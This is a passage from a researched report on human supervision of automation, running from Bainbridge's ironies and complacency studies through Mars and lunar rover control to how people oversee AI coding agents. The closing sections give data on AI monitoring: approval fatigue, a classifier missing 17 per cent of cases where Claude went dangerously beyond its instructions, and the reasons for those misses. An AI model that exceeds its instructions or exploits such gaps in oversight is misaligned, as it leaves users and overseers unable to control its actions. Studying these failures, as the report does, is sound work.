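She argues that designers automate whatever they know how to automate and leave the operator an arbitrary collection of other tasks. The operator mostly has to watch the automatic system and take over when it fails. These failures include situations the designer did not foresee, so the operator gets the hardest cases.

Taking over requires skills that fade without use. An experienced operator can bring a process to a new level smoothly, with few adjustments, while a beginner makes it swing back and forth around the target. After a long time watching a computer do the job, the experienced operator may perform like the beginner. Yet he takes over only when something has gone wrong, so he needs more skill than usual. He makes a change, waits for the result, and cannot easily tell whether a bad reading comes from the fault or from his own correction. A signal delay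 would make this worse, because he would wait longer for each result.

Operators also forget how the plant works. Bainbridge compared this knowledge to a school subject that someone passed an exam in and has not thought about since. She suspected that the automated plants of her day depended on the skills of operators who had once run them by hand, and that the next generation would never acquire those skills.

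Watching an automated system is no easier. Citing experiments on vigilance from around 1950, Bainbridge writes that even a highly motivated person cannot keep effective watch for more than about half an hour on a display where very little happens. An alarm can alert the operator instead, but then somebody has to notice when the alarm breaks. Some plants made operators write down readings at intervals to keep them attentive, but she points out that people can copy numbers without taking them in. The computer may also make decisions faster than a person can, using more factors, so the operator cannot check each decision as it happens and can only judge whether the results look acceptable.

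Operators at one automated plant switched the process to manual during the night shift unless managers were present. This seems to have been their own remedy.

Bainbridge's remedies depend on how much time there is. If shutting down is simple and cheap, the plant should do it automatically. If the process can run safely for several minutes, a person can work out what is wrong and act. A failure that develops within seconds needs a reliable automatic response. If that is impossible and the consequences of failure are unacceptable, the plant should not be built. She also recommends regular practice, at the real controls or in a simulator. The most successful automation may need the most spending on training, because its operators rarely get to practise on the job.

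Bainbridge built this argument from earlier studies and examples and did not test it as a whole. Later experiments tested parts of it.

### Missed failures and slow takeovers

*Performance Consequences of Automation-Induced "Complacency"* (Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh, 1993) reports two experiments, with 40 participants, on how well people spot malfunctions that an automatic routine misses. The routine checked a simulated system over four half-hour sessions. In the main experiment, participants also had to keep a moving target on course and manage fuel. The routine's reliability stayed constant for some of them and switched between low and high every ten minutes for others.

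After about 20 minutes, people whose automated monitor had constant reliability detected far fewer of its failures than people whose monitor varied in reliability. The researchers called this complacency. When monitoring was their only task, people detected failures very efficiently, however reliable the automated monitor was. Complacency here therefore looks more like a way of dividing attention than like laziness, with people paying less attention to a predictable monitor when other tasks visibly need work. Their success when they had only to monitor does not contradict Bainbridge, because each session ended at about the half-hour limit she gives.

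People do get worse at monitoring over longer sessions. In a simulated, partly automated car, they detected hazards less well as a 40-minute drive went on, and worse still when the monitoring was more demanding. They also reported high workload and stress.

In *The Out-of-the-Loop Performance Problem and Level of Control in Automation*, Endsley and Kiris (1995) gave students a navigation task in which an expert system, a program that applies rules taken from human experts, made some or all of the decisions. When the system failed, the students had to decide for themselves. Those with poorer situation awareness, or understanding of what was happening and what would probably happen next, took longer to decide.

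People who had kept more control lost much less awareness. Endsley and Kiris thought the loss most likely came from receiving decisions instead of working them out. A passenger may similarly be unable to retrace a route after riding along it. If they are right, showing a supervisor more information will not fully solve the problem, because he may still not think it through.

More recently, *Effect of Partially Automated Driving on Mental Workload, Visual Behavior and Engagement* (Vasta and Biondi, 2025) combined studies of how partial automation in cars affects drivers' workload, where they look and what else they do. Earlier findings had conflicted. For instance, some studies found a marked increase in glances away from the road, while others did not. Such measures indicate how likely a driver is to be looking when the car makes a mistake, but a driver who is looking can still miss it.

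### Eighteen studies taken together

Experiments of this kind are small, and their results often conflict. In 2014 Linda Onnasch, Christopher Wickens and two colleagues published a meta-analysis (a statistical summary of earlier research) of 18 such experiments, each comparing at least two degrees of automation. The degree rises when the machine has more authority, as on Sheridan and Verplank's ten levels, or when it takes over a later stage of the work, such as choosing an action as well as analysing information.

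For each study, the researchers ranked the conditions from least to most automated and compared that order with the order of the results. This gave each study a number between −1 and +1. It was +1 if every step up in automation brought higher scores, −1 if every step brought lower ones, and 0 if there was no pattern. The researchers then averaged these numbers.

| What the studies measured | Number of studies | Average correlation with more automation |
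|---|---|---|
| Performance while the automation worked | 16 | +0.51 |
| Performance after it broke down | 9 | −0.34 |
| Situation awareness | 11 | −0.29 |
| Workload, as people rated it | 12 | −0.24 |

More automation was associated with better routine performance and, less consistently, with lower workload, but also with lower awareness and worse performance when people had to do the task by hand again. Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues named this trade-off the lumberjack effect, because the higher the trees are, the harder they fall. Their 2020 paper, *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect* (DOA stands for "degree of automation"), gives the example of software that helps surgeons orient themselves during an operation. A more automated version should make surgeons faster and more accurate while it works, but leave them in more trouble when it fails.

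The trade-off was much stronger in the six studies that compared automation that only informs people with automation that also chooses the action. In those studies, the correlation was +0.68 for routine performance and −0.90 for performance after a breakdown. On Lunokhod, this would be the difference between a computer that marks rocks on the driver's screen and one that also picks the route.

The −0.90 correlation calls for caution because only two of the six studies seem to have measured performance after a breakdown, and members of the meta-analysis team ran both. The method also recorded only whether differences were statistically significant, so the correlations show how consistent the direction of the effect is, not how large it is. For example, a correlation of −0.34 could come from people who took a second longer to recover or from people who crashed.

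Wickens gives a possible reason for the boundary in his section of *Human-Automation Interaction Research* (Hancock, Jagacinski and colleagues, 2013), a retrospective by several researchers. People remember actions they chose themselves better than actions chosen by someone or something else. A driver who picks a route around a crater will remember where the crater is, but he may not know there was a crater if the rover picks the route.

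### Whether professionals behave the same way

Fourteen of the 18 studies used students as participants. In *Levels of automation in human factors models for automation design*, Jamieson and Skraaning looked separately at the four studies of professionals and found little sign of the trade-off. More automation improved routine performance among airline pilots, worsened it among military staff who worked with simulated drones, and made no clear difference in the other two studies. Only the study of air traffic controllers measured how people coped after a breakdown, and it found no significant effect. These four studies offer hardly any evidence that the trade-off affects professionals, though they are too few and their results too mixed to rule it out.

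Greg Jamieson and Gyrd Skraaning had spent some twenty years on realistic simulator studies of industrial control. In a 2018 talk, *Apostasy in Level of Automation Modelling*, they described their growing disillusionment with level-of-automation models. They wrote their paper in reply to David Kaber, whose article on the assumptions behind levels of automation had started the exchange. Kaber had accepted that experiments gave inconsistent results and that the models might not describe what operators do in complex systems, but he wanted to keep and refine them, partly because designers had nothing better. Wickens (2017), in *Automation Stages & Levels, 20 Years After*, also defended the approach and proposed simplifications and additions to meet some of Kaber's concerns.

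Jamieson and Skraaning agreed with much of Kaber's criticism and, like him, wanted research in real working conditions. They accepted that the meta-analysis could help designers make predictions for simple tasks. But they saw no reason to expect that finer categories would fix an idea whose predictions had, by their count, been unreliable for 65 years.

Jamieson and Skraaning (2020) then published their own test, *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings*, which put eight licensed operating crews in a simulator of a complete nuclear power plant. The crews followed procedures by hand and with three increasing degrees of computer assistance, and had to deal with a valve that failed to close. Their situation awareness rose with automation, the opposite of what the meta-analysis had found. Automation had no detectable effect on workload or on how well the crews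 handled the fault.

Wickens and colleagues replied that the valve had failed, not the computer assistant, and that a working assistant might well help a crew manage a stuck valve. Jamieson and Skraaning answered that the crews did lose the assistant's help, because the automated procedure could not continue while the valve was open. Both kinds of failure happen in practice, but a procedure that visibly halts is easier to recover from than one that carries on and gives wrong instructions. The experiment did not test the second case.

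The measure of awareness is a weaker point. After each scenario, the crews rated how important various readings had been. As Wickens and colleagues point out, an operator can know that a valve's state matters without knowing whether the valve is open or closed. The crews also reported more problems with being out of the loop as automation increased, so their opinions fitted the trade-off better than their performance did.

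Eight crews may have been too few to reveal a difference. Jamieson and Skraaning conceded that the experiment may have been statistically weak, though they again found no effect on performance after adding data from two more scenarios. They did not measure routine performance, so they could test only half of the trade-off.

Wickens and colleagues concede that the meta-analysis lacked professionals in realistic settings, and they call the effect's relevance there an open question. Wickens had already written in 2013 that such trade-offs were "far from inevitable", and he thought that clear displays and training people to expect the unexpected might reduce them. In one experiment he cited, sounds and visual cues about the automation improved the performance of people operating a rover remotely and reduced their loss of awareness.

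The trade-off is therefore reasonably well supported for people with a few hours of training on a simple task, but unproven for licensed crews who train for faults. Someone who oversees an AI agent alongside her own job may be closer to the students than to the crews, because even if she knows her subject well, few people have practised taking over an agent's half-finished work.

### Catching up is part of the delay

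Bainbridge observed that operators who ran a plant by hand might come into the control room 15 to 30 minutes before taking over, to get a feel for what the process was doing. This helped them anticipate what would happen next and what they would need to do about it. A supervisor who responds to an alarm has no such preparation. She can either act at once on very little information or catch up first while the machine's situation keeps changing.

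The time she spends catching up belongs in the loop time. It falls under human judgement, which now has three parts of its own:

human judgement = noticing + catching up + deciding

A Lunokhod driver had little catching up to do, because throughout a two-hour shift he watched each picture arrive and knew what he had just ordered. The supervisor of a rover that drives itself may have spent the morning on something else. If she needs 15 minutes to understand where it is and why, a rover moving at 2 km/h covers 500 metres before her first informed command, compared with about 4 metres in Lunokhod's shortest control loop. The 15-minute figure is a rough guide at best, because it comes from people preparing for a planned shift at a complicated plant, and a simpler machine should take less time to understand. Even so, 15 minutes is more than twice the time a radio signal takes to reach Mars and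 return when the planet is at its closest.

The same applies to the AI agent in the earlier example, which took 120 actions during a ten-minute wait for its overseer. If she needs another 15 minutes to work out what the agent has done, the total rises to 300, and she now has 180 new actions to review, more than the 120 she started with.

Catching up also lengthens the queue. In the simple queue model used earlier, an answer takes two minutes on average when each request needs a minute and requests fill half of her day. If she needs an extra half minute to remind herself what each task is about, requests fill three quarters of her day and an answer takes six minutes:

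1.5 minutes ÷ 0.25 = 6 minutes

If catching up takes a full extra minute per request, she has no free time left and the queue grows without limit. She can then keep pace only by skipping that step and approving actions she has not understood. A veto window also has to include time for catching up. Ten minutes may be too short for someone who has not followed the task, even if it is plenty for someone who has.

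Stopping a machine requires much less understanding than correcting it. An overseer who sees that an agent is sending messages to the wrong people can halt it immediately and find out afterwards how it got the addresses. If a pause is safe, the machine can pause itself when it calls for help, as Bainbridge recommended for plants that are cheap to shut down. Catching up then takes time, but nothing further goes wrong in the meantime. If a pause is dangerous, as it is for an aircraft in flight, the system has to be kept stable while the overseer catches up, either by a second automatic system or by a person who has been following closely enough to take over at once.

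## Lunar and Mars rovers since the 1990s

No rover drove on another world between 1973 and 1997. In those years, computers became fast enough to map the ground ahead of a moving vehicle from its own camera images. A person could then still steer remotely while the rover blocked any command that would drive it into a hole.

### A rover that can refuse a command

Engineers at Carnegie Mellon University developed this arrangement in the mid-1990s, with a return to the Moon in mind, and called it safeguarded teleoperation. They tested it on Ratler, a four-wheeled prototype from Sandia National Laboratories. Ratler carried a pair of cameras, and a computer worked out distances from the differences between their views.

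A safety program then scored a range of steering directions, from hard left to hard right, by how safely the rover could cross the ground along each one. The driver's steering supplied a second set of scores. Another program combined the two sets and picked the direction with the best result, excluding any that the safety program had ruled out. On open ground, the rover went where the driver pointed it. If he steered at a boulder, it took the best remaining direction, or stopped if there was none.

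By 1995 the navigation system had driven Ratler more than a kilometre over natural ground without a human driver. In 1997 a larger Carnegie Mellon rover, Nomad, covered more than 220 km of the Atacama Desert in Chile, partly by itself and partly controlled by people thousands of kilometres away. These distances are good evidence that the equipment kept working but weaker evidence that the safeguard helped, because measuring its contribution would require the same drivers to repeat the same course with the safeguard on and off.

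On the Moon, such a refusal would not have to wait for a signal from Earth. It would also come before the rover reached the hazard, unlike Lunokhod 1's automatic stop.

A similar division of work can help with handling objects. *Towards Supervising Remote Dexterous Robots Across Time Delay*, by Hambuchen, Bluethmann and colleagues, describes tests at NASA's Johnson Space Center with Robonaut, a humanoid robot with five-fingered hands. An operator needed 25 seconds to grasp a handrail through the robot without a delay and 48 seconds with a two-second delay. The robot took 35 seconds by itself and was gentler, with a peak force of 28 newtons against 137 for the delayed operator. The team wanted software to guess from the operator's first movements what she was reaching for, so that the robot could finish the job while she moved on to the next. They thought sending a robot its plan for a whole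 day was excessive when delays were only seconds.

### Why Mars rovers get a day's orders at once

A radio signal takes about 3 to 22 minutes each way between Earth and Mars, and operators normally plan a rover's work one day at a time. NASA's newest Mars rover, Perseverance, has a top speed of 4.2 cm per second, about a thirteenth of Lunokhod 2's. At that speed it could still travel 100 metres during a 40-minute signal round trip, not counting the time operators need to decide what to do.

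The signal's travel time is still only a small part of the control loop. In *Perseverance Rapid Traverse Campaign*, Rankin, Del Sesto and colleagues (2023) describe what else takes up time. The rover usually has to stand still to communicate, whether directly with Earth or through a Mars orbiter. It also has to wait until its motors are warm, and to stop before the Sun gets low enough to shine into its cameras. During a month in 2022 when the team was trying to cover as much distance as possible, it never planned more than about four and a quarter hours of driving in a sol, a Martian day of 24 hours and 40 minutes.

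The engineers' working hours also add delay. The team plans five days a week, so a Friday plan usually covers three sols. Because a sol is longer than an Earth day, the rover's afternoon falls later each day on the engineers' schedule, and its pictures sometimes arrive after they have gone home. The loop time is therefore usually a sol or more, and a 40-minute round trip for the signal makes up less than 3 per cent of it.

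Planners start with the pictures from the end of the last drive. An analyst checks the rover's condition and decides whether it can drive. The planners then draw the first stretch of the route themselves, up to about 30 metres, because they can see that ground in the pictures. Beyond that, they place waypoints, or intermediate targets, about 120 metres apart and let the rover find its way between them.

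The team can even plan without knowing where the rover is. Over three sols in April 2022, they kept adding waypoints to the end of a route before the results of the previous drive had arrived. The rover recorded which leg it had reached, resumed from there, and covered 699.9 metres.

In October 2023 the team also began using software that adjusts the rover's schedule on the spot, according to how long each activity actually takes (Chien, Francis and Gaines, 2026, *The AI Upgrade Helping Perseverance Work Smarter on Mars*). Before that, the rover followed a schedule that people had fixed in advance, and it stood idle when it finished an activity early. *First autonomous mission planning system to run on another planet* (Aerospace America, 2026) reports a gain in scientific productivity of more than 10 per cent.

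### From Sojourner to Perseverance

All of NASA's Mars rovers have had some ability to drive themselves, but the first four made little use of it.

| Rover | Landed | Main processor | Points measured per step | Typical pause per self-driven step | Share of distance self-driven |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sojourner | 1997 | 2 MHz | 20 | Unknown | No figure |
| Spirit and Opportunity | 2004 | 20 MHz | 10,000 to 50,000 | About 2 minutes | About 5% |
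| Curiosity | 2012 | 133 MHz | 40,000 to 200,000 | About 2 minutes | About 6% |
| Perseverance | 2021 | Two of 133 MHz, plus an image-processing chip | 240,000 to 1,200,000 | None, unless steering | Over 90% |

The technical figures come from Rankin and colleagues. The shares for Spirit, Opportunity and Perseverance come from *NASA’s Perseverance Sets Off-World Record for Total Distance Driven* (2026), a release by NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory, which operates the rovers. The figure for Curiosity is from IEEE Spectrum (2026).

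JPL's figure of over 90 per cent is the share of the distance over which the rover's navigation software evaluated the terrain, not the share over which it chose the path. *Roving on the Edge* (Maimone, Verma and colleagues, 2026) divides the driving up to December 2025 by mode. The rover was free to steer around obstacles for 75 per cent of the distance and followed a path sent from Earth for 23 per cent. Part of the 90 per cent is probably ground that the rover mapped while following a path people had drawn. The 75 per cent is still more than ten times the share on earlier rovers.

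The older rovers seldom drove themselves because it was so slow. They had to stop, take pictures and analyse them before each short move, which could make a drive take four to ten times as long. Planners mostly used self-driving to add some tens of metres to the end of a route they had drawn themselves. Perseverance processes its pictures while its wheels turn. Maimone and colleagues report that it averaged 93 metres an hour when choosing its own way and 82 when following a path from Earth. The two speeds are not directly comparable, since people tend to take over on difficult ground, but self-driving no longer slows the rover down.

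### How the rover checks a path

Perseverance repeats the same steps throughout a self-driven stretch:

1. It photographs the ground with two cameras and builds a map that gives a height for each small square.
2. It generates many candidate paths towards the next waypoint and ranks them by estimated cost.
3. It checks the paths for safety, starting at the top of the list.
4. It takes the best path that has passed by the time it reaches a cut-off.

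The safety check takes the most computation. To calculate exactly how a rover with six wheels on a jointed suspension would sit on rough ground, the computer would have to use repeated approximation at every point along every path. In *Fast Approximate Clearance Evaluation for Rovers with Articulated Suspension Systems*, Otsu and Ghosh (2018) replaced this calculation with a worst-case estimate. The program finds the highest and lowest positions each wheel could have on that patch of ground, then uses them to calculate limits for the rover's tilt, its suspension angles and the clearance under its body.

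If a wheel could come down either on a 20 cm rock or beside it, the program checks both cases and rejects the path if either would bring the body too close to the ground. Because this estimate is conservative, the rover also rejects some paths it could have driven, and among dense rocks it may find no path at all. In 2022 the team chose a 4.8 km route around a field of sand ripples instead of the 2.4 km straight line across it, because they expected self-driving to be much faster on the easier ground.

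The check also covers only the terrain's shape. Soft sand can look flat, and Spirit got stuck in it in 2009 and never drove out. People therefore mark "keep-out zones" on the map around sand traps, crater rims and anything else the rover might not recognise. *Learning to Drive on Mars* (2026) describes an attempt to reduce this reliance on people, using software that learned to recognise hazards by their appearance and fed them into Perseverance's planner on a test rover on Earth.

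### What makes it stop

On most days in the 2022 campaign, the rover drove until its time ran out. One drive ended early because the route led through a narrow gap between two craters, each inside a keep-out zone. The rover estimates its position from its own movements, and the error grows with distance. After 470 metres the possible error was so large that no path through the gap was certain to avoid both zones, so the rover stopped. The planners had expected this might happen, and had in effect set a limit that tightened as the rover's position became less certain.

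The rover also stops if its wheels slip too much. It measures slip by comparing successive pictures to work out how far it has actually moved. This fails where the ground has no features to compare. Maimone and colleagues report that one bland stretch of 75 metres near the rim of Jezero Crater caused 34 failures, 42 per cent of the mission's total so far, and ended two drives.

For the next drive, the planners switched off the usual stop and required only one successful measurement every 20 metres. They could justify this distance because the rover is designed to free itself even after turning its wheels that far without moving forward. The ground there had also proved firm. Lunokhod 1's commander could lift his rover's limits in a similar way, but the Mars team had to decide how much risk to accept before the drive and then wait to learn how it had gone.

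In February 2026 Perseverance also began finding its own position on a map made from orbit, which engineers previously had to do after a few sols of long driving. The rover used a fast commercial processor originally installed to communicate with its helicopter. Some of the processor's memory had become unreliable, so the rover repeated the calculation until two answers agreed to within about 10 cm. The first attempt failed and the next two matched.

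### The drives of December 2025

Humans chose the waypoints until December 2025. On 8 and 10 December, Perseverance drove two routes planned with Claude, Anthropic's AI model. According to JPL's *NASA’s Perseverance Rover Completes First AI-Planned Drive on Mars* (2026), the model analysed pictures from orbit and data on slopes, identified features such as boulder fields and sand ripples, and produced a continuous path with waypoints. Anthropic's *Claude AI Powers NASA's First AI-Planned Mars Rover Drive* adds that Claude built the path from ten-metre segments, criticised and revised its own work, and wrote the commands in the rover's own language.

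JPL's engineers then ran the commands through a "digital twin", a virtual copy of the rover, and checked more than 500,000 variables. They also reviewed the route, and Anthropic reports that they made only minor changes. Ground-level images, which the model had not received, gave a clearer view of sand ripples on both sides of a narrow corridor, and the drivers divided the route there into shorter segments.

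Perseverance drove 210 metres on the first day and 246 on the second, a total of 456 metres, which Anthropic loosely rounded to an "approximately four-hundred-meter path". The second drive took two and a half hours. The rover still used its own software to examine possible paths between the waypoints.

JPL's description of the route as created "without the input of human route planners" is accurate for the first draft, but people supplied the data, tested the commands, changed the route and decided to send it. On Sheridan and Verplank's scale, the model worked at level 5, with people approving a whole drive at once instead of each waypoint. The approvers had a simulator and could draw on a colleague's years of experience, and the rover was not moving while they reviewed the plan.

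This use of AI was meant to save people's time. It had nothing to do with the signal delay, because the planning took place on Earth before anything was sent. Based on two drives, the engineers estimated that the method would halve the time needed to plan a route. Neither organisation has published a comparison with routes that people planned over the same ground.

### Back to the Moon

Direct driving is still a serious option for the Moon, and Mellinkoff, Bailey and colleagues (2017) measured what it requires in *Quantifying Operational Constraints of Low-Latency Telerobotics for Planetary Surface Operations*. They scattered painted rocks in a crater-like hollow in Colorado and had people in a tent steer a small rover to find particular ones. In the first experiment, three operators worked with different frame rates and almost no delay.

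| Pictures per second | Average time to find a rock |
|---|---|
| 6 | 125 s |
| 5 | 151 s |
| 4 | 240 s |

The difference between six and five pictures a second could have been chance, but at four the search became much slower and less predictable. The researchers recommended at least five. Lunokhod's fastest rate, a picture every 3.2 seconds, was one-sixteenth of that. The threshold evidently applies to people who steer continuously, and the Lunokhod crews managed with fewer pictures because they looked, decided and then moved the rover.

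In the second experiment, two operators searched while receiving five pictures a second, with a delay of either 2.6 seconds or at most 0.4 seconds. The longer delay raised the average search time from 188 to 470 seconds. If the extra time was all waiting, the operators paused about once for every second and a half of movement. With only two operators, the 2.5-fold increase is a rough guide. The researchers used the result to argue that astronauts in orbit near the Moon should control rovers on its far side. Control from Earth would involve a delay of at least 2.6 seconds.

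Buslaev and colleagues proposed a different approach to driving in the permanently dark craters near the lunar poles. They accept that people can drive a rover on the sunlit Moon, as the Lunokhod crews did, and that a rover can cover long stretches of Mars by itself. But they expect that neither human drivers nor an autonomous rover would see well enough in a dark crater. The rover would need lamps, and lunar soil reflects light strongly back towards its source, so a lamp beside the camera would hide the shadows that reveal rocks and holes. They suggest mounting the lamps well to one side of the camera.

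In their design, the rover could drive itself completely, or a person could steer while the rover mapped the ground, marked obstacles and suggested a direction. A more powerful computer on Earth would run a copy of the same vision system. The operator could change how much to leave to the machine at any moment. The two would complement each other, since the computer can measure the shape of the ground precisely, while a person is better at guessing whether the soil is soft and at getting out of unforeseen trouble. The 2017 proposal is supported by reasoning rather than test results, and its designers called for trials with simulated lighting to find out whether the vision system would work in the dark.

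NASA's VIPER rover is designed to look for ice near the lunar south pole. Its drivers are to send it to a point a few metres ahead, let it drive there, and study new pictures before choosing the next point. This is move-and-wait with a small amount of supervisory control. VIPER has headlights and a top speed of about 0.7 km/h, roughly a third of Lunokhod 2's. Much of its navigation software runs on Earth, which is practical because the rover can get an answer within seconds. NASA cancelled the mission in 2024, after building the rover. In September 2025 it gave Blue Origin a contract with an option to deliver VIPER to the Moon, with a landing then planned for late 2027.

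### Does a longer delay mean more autonomy?

Mars rovers, which face a longer signal delay than lunar rovers, have also driven themselves more. With a 40-minute round trip, the Perseverance team could exchange pictures and commands only about six times in a four-hour drive, even with unbroken contact. But Opportunity faced the same delay and drove itself for only about 5 per cent of the way. The main difference between the two was how fast they could process pictures. Delay made self-driving desirable from the start, but it became routine only once rovers could do it quickly.

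Other influences on rover autonomy also varied while the signal delay stayed the same. Rankin and colleagues attribute Curiosity's limited self-driving partly to wheel damage and partly to its scientific priorities. Because of darkness, Buslaev and colleagues want lunar rovers to have more autonomy than Lunokhod had, even though the delay is unchanged.

Autonomy does not guarantee progress either. Perseverance passed Opportunity's distance record on 11 October 2026, having driven 45.22 km in five and a half years. Lunokhod 2's crews covered 39 km in less than four months. They had a much faster vehicle and managers who wanted distance, whereas Perseverance often stops to drill and collect samples. Still, people at the controls could drive a rover a long way despite poor pictures and a delay of seconds.

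Supervising a rover continuously takes a lot of staff time. The Lunokhod crews and their specialists had to be on duty whenever the rover moved. Perseverance's robotic operations team has had up to 60 engineers, but they prepare and review drives rather than watch them live. Self-driving also lets the rover travel on weekends when nobody is planning, which would be useful even if Mars were as close as the Moon.

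Perseverance's value is a reason both to let the rover stop itself without asking and to have people check each route before sending it from Earth. NASA has no spare rover to replace it. Engineers designed it to drive 20 km and have since retested its motors so that it can go up to 100 km, partly because NASA may need it for another decade to support the return of its samples to Earth. Lunokhod 2's managers could take more risks with a rover that they expected to last a few months.

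## How people supervise AI agents, 2025 and 2026

Perseverance's engineers approve a whole drive before the rover moves, and nobody on Earth can stop it halfway. A programmer can supervise an AI agent that loosely, approve every action, or switch between the two within an afternoon. Most of the evidence about what people choose comes from programming, because software developers were the first to use agents on a large scale.

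### Where a person can step in

A coding agent works in a loop. Suppose a programmer asks one to find out why an online shop applies a discount twice. The agent's language model picks an action, such as opening a file. Another program carries out the action and returns the result, and the model picks the next action. After dozens of steps, the agent may have read ten files, changed two, run the shop's tests, fixed a mistake the tests revealed and written a summary.

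The programmer can step in at several points, and they differ in what happens if she is slow to respond.

| Point in the work | What the person does | If she doesn't respond |
|---|---|---|
| Before it starts | Sets permissions: which files, commands and websites the agent may use | The limits hold without her |
| Before it starts | Approves or rejects the agent's plan | The agent waits |
| Before an action | Approves or refuses that action | The agent waits |
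| During the work | Interrupts | The agent carries on |
| When the agent is unsure | Answers its question | The agent waits |
| After the work | Reviews the result | The result waits, but commands the agent has run have already taken effect |

In Manual mode, Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, asks before most actions that edit files, run commands or reach the network, according to Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode*. OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, relies more on limits set in advance. OpenAI's *Auto-review* says Codex works inside a sandbox, a closed-off part of the computer, and requests approval when it needs to go outside it. A sandbox limits the damage even if nobody is watching, as the timer did on a Lunokhod run.

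Reviewing the result works well for software, because a programmer can test a draft and throw it away. But people often skip the review. Amplifying's *Coding Agents* covers 230 pull requests (proposed changes to shared code) that agents wrote and projects accepted in May and June 2026. GitHub, the site that hosted them, recorded no human reviewer for 44.3 per cent, though the programmer who ran the agent may have read the code before submitting it.

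Someone who runs many agents at once can realistically step in only when something goes wrong. *Agentic Autonomy Levels*, an essay for software engineers, calls this "management by exception" and warns that it can lead to long review queues and ignored alerts.

### What Anthropic's usage data contain

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (February 2026) gives the most detailed public figures. It measures Claude Code's work in turns. A turn starts when Claude Code begins working and ends when it finishes, asks a question or is interrupted by the user. The median turn lasted about 45 seconds. The longest 0.1 per cent lasted more than 45 minutes in early January 2026, up from under 25 minutes three months earlier, and then became somewhat shorter.

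At the earlier figure of five seconds per action, an agent takes nine actions in a 45-second turn and 540 in a 45-minute turn. Most turns are therefore short enough for a person to follow, but someone who looks away during one of the longest may have hundreds of actions to catch up on.

Users supervised differently as they gained experience.

| | Newer users | Experienced users |
|---|---|---|
| Sessions with full auto-approval | About 20% | Over 40% |
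| Turns the user interrupted | About 5% | About 9% |

People who trust the agent enough to stop approving its actions also interrupt it more, because interrupting is then their main way to correct it while it works. A user who approves each action can refuse a bad one before it happens, so she rarely needs to interrupt.

Suppose users interrupt 1 per cent of turns when they approve each action and 21 per cent when they don't, and that sessions of both kinds have equally many turns. The shift in approval would then account for the whole rise in interruptions:

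20% of sessions auto-approved: 0.8 × 1% + 0.2 × 21% = 5%

40% of sessions auto-approved: 0.6 × 1% + 0.4 × 21% = 9%

The 1 and 21 per cent are invented, but both trends can rise together in this way even if nobody becomes more watchful. Experienced users may also give the agent harder tasks, which need more correction, and they may have differed from other users from the start. The approval figures cover accounts opened after 19 September 2025, so someone who had reached 750 sessions by mid-February had averaged about five a day.

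Anthropic plausibly interprets the rise in interruptions as a sign of active monitoring, but the data do not show whether the interruptions came in time. The data record that a user stopped the agent, but not what it had already done or whether any damage could be undone. They also do not include cases in which a user should have interrupted but didn't notice the problem.

Many interruptions had little to do with preventing harm. In about a third, the user supplied missing technical information or a correction. In 17 per cent, the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much. In another 19 per cent, the user already had enough help, wanted to do the next step herself or had changed her mind about the task.

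Claude Code also stopped by itself to ask questions, more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. The most common reason was to offer a choice between approaches (35 per cent), while requests for approval made up 11 per cent. An agent that stops when it is unsure can help a slow overseer, because it waits for her. But it has to recognise that it is unsure, and Anthropic cautions that Claude may not be stopping at the right moments.

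Anthropic assessed the risk of individual actions using 998,481 actions by agents that its customers had built on its models, rather than data from Claude Code sessions. Claude judged 0.8 per cent of them, about 8,000, to be irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer. Claude judged each action separately, so it could miss harm that built up over several steps. Some of the actions also took place in simulations. The sample gives more weight to agents that take many small steps, such as repeatedly editing the same file, which probably makes irreversible actions look rarer than they would in a count of whole tasks.

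### How often people refuse

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that users accepted 93 per cent of permission prompts, and that over time people stop paying close attention to what they approve. Anthropic's later article, *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), puts the rate at 97 per cent.

A high acceptance rate doesn't prove that people are careless. If one request in a thousand is dangerous, a perfect reviewer accepts 99.9 per cent of requests, and somebody who clicks "approve" without reading accepts all of them. A researcher has to know which requests are dangerous to tell the two reviewers apart.

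Anthropic arranged such a test with 1,053 paid professional testers, who did programming work in an environment built for the study. Partway through each session, the text of one permission prompt was replaced with a clearly dangerous command. Approving it did no damage. The testers knew they were being evaluated but not what was being measured.

People refused the dangerous command in 143 sessions, or 13.6 per cent. They caught it about 17 per cent of the time when it came early in a session, and about 5 per cent of the time after 50 or more prompts. This resembles the complacency that earlier researchers found in people watching reliable automation, although these people had to click a button each time.

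The testers had less to lose than a programmer working on her own company's systems. They may have assumed that nothing in a test environment could do real damage, in which case real users would be more careful. But people who know they are being evaluated usually try harder. The experiment is good evidence that many people stop reading a long series of prompts, but the catch rate could be quite different at work.

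Users examined plans much more closely than single actions, rejecting 39 per cent of the plans Claude Code presented, compared with 3 per cent of single actions. A plan contains more to disagree with, and many rejections probably concerned taste or priorities rather than danger. Even so, users must have read at least some of the plans to reject so many.

By June 2026, 62 per cent of Claude Code users had also weakened per-step approval at some point, either by switching the checks off or by telling it not to ask again about shell commands, the typed instructions that control a computer. A quarter of interactive sessions began with all permission checks bypassed.

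### Approval by a second model

Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* points out that a user who must approve every file change and command can't start a large task and walk away. In auto mode, which Anthropic introduced in March 2026, a second AI model, called a classifier, allows or blocks each action in the user's place.

The check works in steps:

1. Actions that only read information go ahead, and so do edits to files inside the project, which the user can review and undo later.
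2. A fast filter looks at everything else and either allows it or marks it as suspicious.
3. The classifier reasons about the suspicious actions and makes a final decision.
4. If it blocks an action, the agent looks for a safer way. After three blocks in a row or twenty in a session, a person has to take over.

The classifier reads the user's messages and the agent's commands, but not the agent's explanations. Anthropic removed the explanations so that they could not sway the classifier toward approving a command.

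On 10,000 real actions by Anthropic's employees, the system blocked 0.4 per cent of the harmless ones. It missed 17 per cent of 52 real actions in which Claude had gone dangerously beyond its instructions. With so few cases, the true miss rate could reasonably be between about 9 and 30 per cent. Somebody had refused or later flagged each of the 52, so the test excludes mistakes that nobody noticed.

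In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier identified the danger but wrongly inferred that the user had agreed to it. The classifier has to infer what the user meant, and a user who asks an agent to "clean up" a proposed change has not necessarily agreed to let it overwrite the project's history.

In the experiment with the testers, auto mode blocked 89 per cent of the same dangerous commands.

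| | Auto mode blocked it | Auto mode allowed it |
|---|---|---|
| **Tester refused it** | 137 | 6 |
| **Tester approved it** | 800 | 110 |

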